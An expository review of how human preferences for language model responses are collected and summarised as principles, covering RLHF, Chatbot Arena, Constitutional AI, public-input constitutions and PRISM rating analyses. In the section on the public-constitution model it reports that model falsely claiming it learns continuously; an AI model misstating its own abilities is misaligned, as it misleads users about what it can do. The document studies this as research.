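# Describing human preferences for language model responses as general principles, and how those principles are elicited

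## Preference data, principles and stylistic axes

Large language models generate text in response to a prompt, and developers train and rank them partly using people's judgements of that text. The most common form of judgement is the pairwise preference, which records a prompt, two responses to it, and which response a person chose. These records don't include people's reasons, so researchers try to describe the choices with a short list of general principles, such as "choose the more truthful answer". Some researchers ask people for the principles directly. Others infer them from the choices, draw on the reasons people give, or fit statistical models to measurable properties of the responses.

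### Collecting and using preferences

The people who compare responses are called raters, or "annotators" in many papers, and they come from two main sources, one of which is paid work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to help train its InstructGPT models. Each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, so a ranking of nine responses gave 36 preferences. The contractors mostly judged responses to prompts that OpenAI's customers had written, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that contractors could misjudge what a customer wanted.

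The other source is the public. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons because anyone can pick the better of two answers, while they saw no way to get so many strangers to apply the same grading rubric.

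Later evidence supports that decision. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, followed 1,260,967 Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change over the period. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1%. Yet in 2024, when the data are densest, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. People's standard for an acceptable answer moved while their ordering of the two models stayed put. (This is a finding about averages. It leaves room for people to have changed their reasons for preferring the stronger model.)

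Most uses of pairwise preferences rest on one formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a score $s$ and sets the probability that A beats B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. A one-point lead gives a chance of about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%.

The first use is training a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the $s$ of the formula. Training adjusts the network until the responses people chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Caputo (2026) writes in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*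 that all the leading models use it or one of its descendants.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the language model's own probabilities, compared with those of a fixed reference copy, can serve as the reward. Training can then directly raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this makes the method simpler to implement and more stable.

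Leaderboards apply the formula to whole models. Chatbot Arena estimates one score per model from all the votes and ranks the models by score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports over 3 million votes. Simpler leaderboards report a win rate, the percentage of prompts on which raters prefer a model's response to a fixed reference model's.

Each of these uses reduces a choice to which response won, so a rater who picked a response because it was correct contributes the same data as one who picked it because it sounded confident. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) argue that neither reward models nor summary statistics can explain why people prefer one text to another, and that reading the many long response pairs by hand is usually not feasible either. Some public records contain even less information. The Arena log that Chen and colleagues analysed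 covers 1.8 million votes and includes the models, time, language, prompt and answer lengths, and tags for prompt difficulty, but none of the text that people read before voting.

The lack of recorded reasons matters more because raters' reasons are sometimes poor. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters sometimes favoured assertive or grammatically correct text over truthful text. A developer who trains a model on such choices may make it more assertive without intending to, and a leaderboard based on them will rank that model too high.

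### One choice described three ways

Suppose a rater sees the prompt "Why is my bread so dense?" and two responses. (The example is invented.)

Response A: "Your dough probably needed more time to rise. Next time, wait until it has doubled in size before you bake it."

Response B: "Density in bread may result from insufficient fermentation, inactive yeast, excess flour or inadequate kneading. Each of these factors should be considered in turn, since their effects on the crumb are similar."

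The rater chooses A. One could describe this choice by the principle "choose the response that tells the user what to do next", since A gives the user an instruction to follow the next time they bake, while B lists possible causes. One could also describe it as a choice of the friendlier response, on a stylistic axis from formal to friendly, or of the shorter one, since A has 21 words and B has 32.

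All three descriptions fit, and it would be easy to invent more ("choose the response that commits to one cause"). The record gives no reason to prefer any of them. Only further choices could, and only on pairs of responses for which the descriptions imply different choices, such as a long, friendly answer with clear instructions and a short, formal one without any.

A principle is a rule in ordinary language that specifies which of two responses is better. A constitution is a list of such principles that developers or researchers use to judge responses or train a model. General principles are those people hold about AI behaviour before they see any particular responses, while contextual principles come from their reactions to particular responses.

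A stylistic axis is a named dimension with two poles along which two responses can differ. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that searches for such axes automatically. It calls each axis a "vibe" and defines it by a short text that explains what counts as low and high. Neither pole is better by definition. To learn whether people prefer friendly answers to formal ones, a researcher has to compare the answers' positions on the axis with people's actual choices, and the preference may well differ between questions about cooking and questions about contracts.

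A feature is any measurable property of a response, such as its length or whether it contains a refusal. Like a stylistic axis, a feature doesn't show which responses people prefer until someone relates it to their choices. The terms sometimes overlap. "Choose the shorter response" is a principle based on a feature, and a position on an axis becomes a feature once someone assigns it a number.

A program can count words, but deciding which of two responses is friendlier or better fits a principle takes a reader. For thousands of pairs, researchers usually use a judge model, a language model prompted to pick the better response or the one that better fits a given principle. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found that GPT-4, with a single prompt, agreed with human raters 65% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (66%). Its verdicts varied much less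 than people's, so to imitate a group of raters, Dubois and colleagues had to combine 13 differently prompted judges and flip a quarter of the verdicts at random. Any result from a judge model depends on how the model applies the principle, so a principle can fail a test because people do not hold it or because the judge misapplied it.

### From principles to choices: Constitutional AI

Researchers first used written principles to generate preference data, and later tried to infer principles from such data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without asking people to label harmful responses. They first had a model answer prompts designed to elicit harmful content, critique each answer using a principle, and revise it. They then trained a model on the revisions. In the second stage, that model generated two responses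 to each prompt, and a judge model received the conversation, both responses and one principle drawn at random from a set of 16. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for the two responses became the pair's label. Bai and colleagues mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and continued as in ordinary RLHF. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. Bai and colleagues favoured this approach partly because anyone can read 16 principles, whereas no one can feasibly summarise tens of thousands of human labels. They acknowledge that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. Findeis and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting from the choices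 and looking for the list of principles that would best allow a judge model to reproduce them.

### Four recurring datasets

Most of the evidence on principles comes from a handful of public collections, and four of them recur.

- PRISM, from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*: 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, scored the answers of 21 models on a slider from 1 to 100 in 8,011 live conversations, after a survey about what they wanted from AI.
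- AlpacaEval, whose human judgements come from the AlpacaFarm project: four raters each chose between two responses on the same 648 items.
- Chatbot Arena: visitors to the site voted on two anonymous models' answers to prompts of their own, with about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024.
- HelpSteer2: paired responses to 10,679 prompts, each scored by annotators on five attributes with a five-point scale, as *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) summarises it; the rating guide in *HelpSteer2* (2024) runs from 0 to 4 for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness.

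Two of these contain choices and two contain scores. A researcher can turn two scores into a choice by taking the higher one as the winner, but can't turn a choice back into scores, which was one reason Kirk and colleagues used a slider. Scores also preserve the strength of a preference, but they are harder for raters to give and less comparable from one person to the next.

PRISM participants and Arena visitors wrote their own prompts, so they knew what they wanted from an answer. Kirk and colleagues told the models in PRISM to keep their responses to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not sway the ratings. The Arena had no such limit, and responses in its January 2024 data averaged 269 tokens (words or pieces of words). If an analysis finds that length matters on the Arena but not in PRISM, the reason may be that instruction rather than any difference between the people.

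### Predicting choices and explaining them

One question is whether a few principles can predict people's choices. The usual test is to give a judge model a constitution, have it choose between pairs of responses for which the human choice is known, and measure how often the two agree. This share is the constitution's reconstruction accuracy. Random guessing gets 50%, and a perfect score is out of reach because raters disagree among themselves. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If raters vote independently and come from a single pool, then at that level of agreement even a method that always picked the more popular response would match an individual rater only about 73% to 84% of the time, and no method that sees only the prompt and the responses could do better. The low figure applies if raters are unanimous on some pairs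 and evenly split on the rest, and the high one if they split in the same proportion on every pair. Ouyang and colleagues' six-billion-parameter reward models, which contain no readable principles, reached 72.4% on the raters who had supplied their training data and 69.6% on raters who had not. A score in the high sixties on such data would therefore be good for a short list of principles, but the same score would be poor on data where raters nearly always agree.

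A principle can predict people's choices accurately without explaining why they made them. If raters prefer practical answers, and the practical answers in a dataset also happen to be shorter, "choose the shorter response" would predict most choices even if no rater cared about length. A developer who trained a model on that principle would get short answers, whether or not they were practical. Raters' own accounts of their reasons can also provide evidence of why they chose as they did, as can experiments that change one property of a response and leave the others alone.

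## Asking people which principles an AI should follow

The simplest way to find out which principles people hold is to ask them before they have read any responses. The answers come in ordinary language, though people have to know what they want from an AI and be able to put it into words. Researchers ran the main studies of this kind in 2023 and 2024. In one, the public proposed rules and voted on them. In another, the public voted on goals and experts wrote rules to meet them, and in a third a chatbot interviewed people about what matters in a particular situation. (Kirk and colleagues also had PRISM participants describe in free text how an AI should behave.)

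### Voting on rules: Collective Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues chose the principles for the first Constitutional AI models themselves. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a team from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project instead asked the public which principles an AI should follow.

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, matching the adult population on age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had recently read news about it, because pilots without this filter attracted spam. The filter probably skewed the sample towards people interested in the technology, although the researchers expected it to cause little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. Plenty of people have heard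 of ChatGPT without talking about it in the past month.

Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could write new statements. The researchers seeded the site with 21 statements as examples, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then cut the pool to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution can't satisfy, such as that the AI should report illegal activity.

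To choose among the 275, they sorted participants into opinion groups according to how they had voted. One statistical procedure placed each person on a two-dimensional map, and a clustering algorithm then divided the map into two groups. Each statement $s$ received a score for group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the estimated probabilities that a random member of each group $g$ agrees with it:

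$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other support scores 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. The cutoff fell there because the researchers kept the 95 highest-scoring statements, to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They did this partly because a constitution of similar length was more likely to work with their unmodified training procedure.

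Three researchers then merged overlapping statements by hand, such as "AI should be easily understandable" and "The ai should give clear and concise answers". Finally, they rewrote each statement as an instruction to a judge model, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This produced a public constitution of 75 principles.

Huang and colleagues tried to change as little as possible when rewriting participants' statements, but the template changes the meaning. Participants agreed that an AI should encourage users to consult other sources, which is a standard many responses can meet. The resulting principle favours the response that "most encourages the user to look to other sources", so more encouragement is always better. Someone who asks why their bread is dense could agree with the original statement and still not want the answer that pushes them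 hardest towards other websites.

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, which had 58 principles and drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The public placed more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. Over half of the public's principles encourage good behavior, whereas Anthropic's more often discourage bad behavior. Anthropic's list also included principles against giving medical advice and in favor of responses that no one would mind showing to children. The public's 75 principles have no close match for either, although one seed statement was against seeming to give official medical or legal advice.

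### What the public's principles did to a model

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds. Both models had the same size and design as Claude Instant 1.2, a 2023 Anthropic model.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
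| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The Elo scores come from paid raters who talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A gap of 22 points means the higher-scoring model wins about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues label the last row "harmfulness" in their table but call it "harmlessness" in their text, so it is unclear which model did better. They describe the difference in that row as only just statistically significant.

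The models differed most clearly in social bias. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions tested with BBQ, a benchmark that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out the relevant facts. The drop was comparatively large for disability, which Huang and colleagues tentatively connect to the public's principle about accessibility.

Although a representative sample had supplied the principles, the public model's answers to political opinion polls matched those of every political group slightly less well than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give opinions, in keeping with the principles about impartiality. If they are right, the result counts in the method's favour, since participants had asked for a neutral AI, which wouldn't answer like any political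 group.

None of these tests measures whether the model follows its constitution, and Huang and colleagues say they had no method for that. They offer sample answers instead, and one of these shows how a principle that sounds good can lead to a false answer. The public constitution favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and claimed that it learned continuously. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution said, correctly, that its knowledge did not change after training. Huang and colleagues count this exchange as evidence that each model's behaviour matched its constitution, though it is only one example. But the people who wanted an AI to learn from its mistakes probably didn't want it to claim an ability it lacked.

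Participants had little chance to foresee this, because they saw no examples of model behaviour. Huang and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with the lack of discussion between participants and their own many choices in selecting, merging and rewriting statements. They also gave every principle the same weight and left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The bread question from the previous section produces such a conflict. One public principle, which calls for "clear and concise answers", favours the short response about letting the dough rise, while another, which calls for the response that "most acknowledges more than one correct answer", favours the one that lists several causes. Constitutional AI draws one principle at random for each comparison, so the preferred response would depend on which principle was drawn.

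### Majority rule and agreement across groups

Caputo objects that the collective process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The principles that most participants chose would govern the model in every conversation, even with people who voted against them.

For the selection of principles, this objection has a fairly good reply. Suppose two-thirds of participants form one opinion group and all support a statement, while only half of the other group does. The statement has 83% support in a simple count, but its group-aware consensus is 0.5, well below the threshold of 0.723. With two groups, a statement could enter the constitution only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed, and if one group was at that minimum, the other had to be unanimous.

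That protection only extends to minorities that the clustering algorithm detects. If a tenth of each group opposes a statement, it still scores 0.81 and passes comfortably, however strongly those people feel, because votes don't record intensity. The reply also doesn't address the second half of Caputo's objection, because even a principle with very broad support applies to the people who rejected it.

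Selecting for agreement has a cost as well, since people agree most easily on statements that commit them to little. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, make this criticism of Collective Constitutional AI, and their example is a principle that made it into the final list: "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." A judge model that receives this instruction has to decide for itself which qualities are good, so the public has delegated the question back to the model. (Not all of their examples are fair. They also list "The AI should not give advice" among the values that the process surfaced as shared, but Huang and colleagues rejected that statement for lack of support.)

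Selecting only statements that both groups support also excludes contested questions. Participants voted on whether an AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and on whether it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement won support across both groups, so the constitution contains neither. That seems right if the aim is a list nearly everyone accepts, but it leaves the model without guidance on a question that divides people. Huang and colleagues cite the low polarisation of the votes as a sign of common ground. On the median statement, the shares of agree and disagree votes were 75 percentage points apart. How much common ground this shows depends on how many of the 275 statements people were likely to dispute.

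### Public goals and expert rules: Chain of Alignment

One way to deal with vague principles is to let the public keep them general and have someone else supply the detail. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, argue that another benefit of this approach is that each group contributes only what it knows. Their example is a woman who compares responses to a person in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive and chooses the response she thinks will help most, but she has no medical training and may be wrong. Her choice mixes a judgement about what should happen with a prediction about what will cause it, so two people who want the same outcome can appear to disagree. The same problem arises if they vote on rules, because choosing a rule also involves predicting its effects.

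Konya and colleagues therefore asked the public only about objectives, meaning the outcomes an AI's behaviour should bring about or avoid and the values it should respect. They tested this approach on three kinds of mental-health prompt, from requests for information to high-risk queries. About 300 Americans first discussed what they wanted in an online dialogue, and GPT-4 turned the statements with the widest agreement into draft objectives. Seven mental-health experts refined these in a two-hour workshop. About 300 other members of the public then voted on the refined objectives, and the researchers kept those with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every segment of the population. They defined these segments by characteristics such as age, religion, education and political party, whereas Huang and colleagues had derived their groups from the votes.

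Support for the final sets of objectives ranged from 96% to 98% and was at least 92% in every segment. An earlier project that used a similar process to write a policy on mental health reached 76%. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating goals from predictions explains the gap, since people agree more easily on objectives than on policies. That is plausible, but the two projects asked about different texts, and an objective also attracts more support when it rules out less.

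With help from GPT-4, the experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each kind of prompt and judged whether each rule would advance or hinder each objective. A rule's score was the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged over the objectives. The average score was 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. Konya and colleagues call this reasonable alignment, but it means that, on average, at most about two-thirds of the experts expected a given rule to advance a given objective. This may be partly because a rule written for one objective often doesn't affect the others.

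GPT-4o graded how well a response followed each applicable rule. The overall score was a weighted average of these grades, with more weight on the rules that the experts thought most useful. The researchers tested this on 65 responses that mental-health experts had separately rated for how well they served the objectives, and the correlation between the scores and the ratings was 0.841. The score also distinguished responses that the experts considered aligned with the objectives from those they considered misaligned, with an AUC of 0.964. This means it would rank a random aligned response above a random misaligned one about 96% of the time.

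This is good evidence that a judge model with written rules can imitate expert judgement on mental-health prompts, although 65 responses is a small test, as Konya and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't show that the public would prefer the high-scoring responses, because the public voted only on the objectives and never rated a response. Konya and colleagues would defend this choice on the grounds that an untrained reader's preference may rest on a mistaken prediction. Their argument is strongest where experts can settle most of the questions that remain once people agree on the goal. It is weaker for a request to make an email sound warmer, where it is hard to name an expert other than the person who asked.

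### Values in particular situations: the moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues instead try to get more specific answers from the public. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and had each pick one of three deliberately divisive prompts. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one was from a parent whose son would not do his homework, and one was a question about which weapons the January 6 rioters had used. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed each participant about what an AI should consider when it responds.

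The interviewer tried to get past slogans. If someone answered "Abortion is murder", it might ask about a time when they had made a choice based on that value, or about a person they admired, and what they or that person had paid attention to. It used the answers to write a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The participant could edit the card. For the abortion prompt, one criterion was whether the AI could encourage the person to make her own choice without imposing any other agenda, and another was whether it could help her find people with more wisdom and life experience. Klingefjord and colleagues excluded criteria that were only means to an end. They report that 97% of participants arrived at a card.

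Participants next compared values. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a character moved from one value to another in a given context, such as advising someone in distress, and participants said whether the character had become wiser. The researchers defined value A as wiser than value B in a context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B there, perhaps because A captures what mattered about B or balances it with something else. If a majority of participants said the character had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one. The network of 85 values and 100 arrows is called the "moral graph".

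To find the leading values in each context, they used PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages by the links between them. If some participants judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, then D also benefits from the votes that A received. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted experts' values to be able to rank highly without anyone having to appoint experts beforehand. As a check, they tracked "Informed Autonomy", the value card most common among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. It climbed the PageRank ranking as more votes came in, but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This result covers one value on one prompt, so it illustrates the mechanism more than it tests it.

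About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. The researchers also ran two Polis exercises for comparison, including a repeat of Huang and colleagues' study, and the interviews scored higher on every relevant question. The researchers attribute the lack of conflict to the interviews, since two people with opposing slogans can turn out to care about compatible things.

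GPT-4 may also explain the participants' agreement. It conducted the interviews and wrote the cards and stories, and the researchers had prompted it to make each move from one value to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Participants who agreed may have been responding to a persuasive story, and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that they don't know how far a convincing story could sway people. The method also still relies on majority rule, because each arrow depends on a majority vote.

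The values on these cards are tied to situations, but they still count as general principles because participants had not read any model responses. When Klingefjord and colleagues published, they had not yet trained a model on the graph, and they said they did not know whether users would prefer such a model.

### Endorsing a principle and choosing by it

All three studies measure what people will endorse when someone asks them how an AI should behave. This is the right evidence for some purposes, such as when a company wants rules its users would accept. The company can't learn which rules those are from users' choices between responses on topics like bread. The quality of the evidence depends on how much thought went into the endorsement. A 15-minute interview about a person's own past choices involves much more reflection than a quick series of agree and disagree votes. The wording of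 the question matters too, because what people want from their own assistant may differ from what they would impose on everyone. In a small survey, *Beyond Preferences* (2026) asks separately which of two finished constitutions people prefer for themselves and which they prefer for governing AI across the US population.

Endorsements are weaker evidence about which of two responses people would choose. Someone can sincerely agree that an AI should be impartial and still choose the response that takes their side. People who agree on the principle can also disagree about which response is impartial. Nor does an agree vote show how much impartiality a person would give up for a clearer answer, a trade that people often have to make when comparing real responses. When endorsement and choice conflict, the endorsement may still be the better guide. If people say they want truthful answers but pick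 assertive ones, a developer could reasonably go by what they said. But to know that the conflict exists, the developer needs data on both endorsements and choices, from the same people where possible, as in PRISM.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study in which about 1,000 people living in 19 countries judged responses without first stating any principles. OpenAI wanted to compare their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. OpenAI chose prompts whose ideal answer was open to dispute. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political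 content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This suggests that written principles and people's rankings can agree on difficult prompts, at least when the principles are as detailed as OpenAI's. But OpenAI notes that the ranking model's earlier training included data related to human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the Spec. The model might have agreed with people quite often without the Spec, so measuring the Spec's contribution would require a run without it.

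OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would bring it closer to people's rankings. A reasoning model proposed some changes and tested whether they improved agreement, and a researcher proposed others after reading the judgements. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so we don't know whether they would endorse the rules drawn from their rankings. OpenAI also partly answers Caputo's remaining objection, that one set of principles binds everyone. It accepts that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, and suggests that a company could eventually offer several defaults that reflect different values.

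Public input has had less effect elsewhere. Caputo notes that in October 2023, when Anthropic announced its results, Claude still used the constitution the company had written. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, concludes that efforts to democratise alignment "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted". OpenAI's revisions are only a modest exception, since its internal reviewers decided which changes to accept.

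*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses the public constitution's 75 principles to evaluate models, with GPT-5.2 ranking their answers against each principle. One attraction is that the principles came from a different group of people than the PRISM raters. The vague principles are a problem here too, because a ranking by "most good qualities" mostly reflects GPT-5.2's idea of a good answer. *Living constitutions* (2026), a proposal for models that countries develop for their own public, would have participants draft a constitution and then repeatedly test, criticise and revise it. If they could read the responses that each draft produced, they could reword a principle such as the one about learning from mistakes before anyone relied on it.

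## Whether stated priorities match the ratings people give

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked people what they wanted from an AI and had the same people rate its answers, so researchers can compare the two. In a survey before the conversations, participants used sliders to show how much they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". A person's slider setting for an attribute, such as factuality, is their stated priority. Seven of these attributes come up again later in the study: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, diversity of viewpoints, creativity, and whether a response reflects the participant's own values.

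Kirk and colleagues then asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something connected to their values and two about a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the top-scoring model. Afterwards, the participant rated that model's first answer on the seven attributes, rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it, and wrote feedback in their own words.

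Nearly everyone said that factuality, helpfulness and fluency were important, with averages between 86 and 90 out of 100. Opinions about the importance of shared values were spread across the whole scale, with an average of 54. Kirk and colleagues found that these stated priorities correlated only weakly with the attribute ratings people gave after their conversations. They suspected that differences between conversations, between models or in the design of the two tasks might explain this.

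### Which features went with high ratings

In the working paper *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the same data to examine how people's stated priorities relate to the scores they gave. Of PRISM's 1,500 survey participants, 1,396 also held conversations, and the analysis covers 29,347 of the opening answers they scored. Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each answer. Seven are text proxies, each meant to represent one attribute from the survey. The other five are properties the survey didn't ask about: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases of praise or validation, and refusals or "as an AI" disclaimers.

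The proxies are crude, so Chen and colleagues tested whether a chosen answer's lead on each proxy went with a higher rating from the participant on the matching attribute. The last column of the table gives these associations on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 would be a very strong one.

| Attribute | Text proxy | Association with the perceived attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Absence of defects, such as an ending in mid-sentence | 0.09 |
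| Diversity | Phrases such as "some people argue" | 0.08 |
| Values | Similarity to the participant's self-description | 0.02 |
| Factuality | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.01 |
| Helpfulness | Similarity to the prompt | 0.01 |
| Creativity | Variety of vocabulary | 0.01 |
| Safety | Phrases that express caution | −0.01 |

Only the first two proxies had much connection with what participants perceived. A made-up statistic raises the factuality proxy as much as a real one does. Length predicted perceived factuality (0.09) better than the factuality proxy did, and lists and headings predicted perceived helpfulness (0.07) better than the helpfulness proxy did.

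To relate features to ratings, Chen and colleagues compared each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. This removes differences between easy and hard prompts, and between generous and harsh raters. Their model of the score that person $i$ gives answer $j$ in conversation $c$ is, with the test for stated priorities included,

$$s_{icj} = \alpha_c + \sum_k (\beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik})\,x_{cjk} + \mu_{m(j)} + \pi_{p(j)} + \varepsilon_{icj}$$

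Here $\alpha_c$ is the general level of scores in the conversation and $x_{cjk}$ is the answer's value on feature $k$. The terms $\mu$ and $\pi$ allow for the model that wrote the answer and its position on the screen, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The coefficient $\beta_k$ is the average revealed weight of the feature, meaning the number of rating points that go with a one-standard-deviation increase in it. $S_{ik}$ is the person's stated priority for the matching attribute, relative to their other priorities, and $\gamma_k$ measures the match between the two. If it is positive, people who care more about an attribute also reward it more. (The five features without a survey question have no $S$.)

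Length had the largest average weight, at 5.56 points, followed by similarity to the prompt (3.69), lists and headings (1.93), and absence of defects (1.58). Refusals and disclaimers had an average weight of −2.14 points, and cautious phrases made almost no difference. The result for length is surprising because PRISM set a 50-word limit, though the models didn't fully comply and the median answer had 57 words. Longer answers may also contain more of what the person asked for, so the result doesn't show that people reward length for its own sake.

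The models also dated from late 2023. About 13% of the answers stopped in mid-sentence because they hit a generation limit, and a few continued with invented dialogue. Some of the weights may therefore reflect faults that current models seldom have. As a partial check, Chen and colleagues looked at later turns, where participants scored two answers from the same model. The weights from the opening answers predicted the preferred answer in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, slightly better than chance. The effects of length, similarity to the prompt, absence of defects and refusals all kept the same direction.

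Stated priorities hardly matched the weight people gave to text proxies in their ratings. People whose priority for an attribute was one standard deviation higher rewarded its proxy by an average of only 0.09 points more on a 100-point scale (the mean $\gamma$ over the seven attributes, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.25). The only sign of a match was for helpfulness. People who gave it a high absolute rating put more weight on similarity to the prompt (0.50 points), but the corresponding result for relative priorities was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

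### Three ways to measure an attribute

A result near zero could mean that people's priorities are only weakly related to their ratings, or that counting capitalised words is a bad way to measure factuality. Chen and colleagues therefore measured each attribute in two other ways.

One measure was a weighted composite of all twelve features. They weighted each feature by their estimate of how strongly it predicted participants' perceptions of an attribute, so length could contribute to the measure of factuality. The other measure used the perceptions directly. For each of the 21 models, they averaged how well other participants thought its answers had done on the attribute. They couldn't compare a participant's own perceptions across the four answers in a conversation, because participants rated the attributes of only the answer they had scored highest.

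People who care about factuality might also be quicker to see it in an answer, which could by itself make their priorities appear to match their ratings. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted from each person's perceptions the part that their own priorities predicted. They also built both measures on a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half. The table gives the average $\gamma$ for each measure, first from a separate analysis and then from one analysis that includes all three.

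| Measure of the attribute | Separately | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Weighted composite of features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Stated priorities match ratings when perceptions are the measure. The gap of 0.85 between perceptions and proxies stayed above zero when the researchers repeated the whole construction on resampled participants, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.12. The composite falls between the two, and the data can't clearly distinguish it from either.

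People's stated priorities contain information about particular attributes, so their match with ratings doesn't depend only on the models' overall quality. Quality alone could have produced the match if people with strong priorities simply reward good models more, because perceptions of the models were very similar across attributes (the average correlation was 0.92). A model seen as factual was nearly always seen as helpful too. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by pairing each priority with perceptions of the wrong attribute, such as factuality with creativity, and the average match fell from 0.93 to −0.06. When they instead removed each model's overall quality from the perceptions, a match of 0.29 remained, still clearly above zero.

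The match was strongest for helpfulness (1.50) and fluency (1.43) and close to zero for shared values (0.17). The low figure for shared values is perhaps unsurprising, because knowing whether other people think a model reflects their values doesn't help much in predicting whether it will reflect yours. The method therefore works worst for the attribute whose importance people disagreed about most.

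### Requests and reasons in people's own words

The survey didn't cover length, but some participants raised it themselves in their written feedback. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect explicit requests. With these rules, they found that 7% of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% asked at least once for longer or more detailed ones. An independent coder confirmed about three-quarters of the detected requests. The rules detected only about a fifth of all requests and missed most of the indirect ones, such as a wish for more examples.

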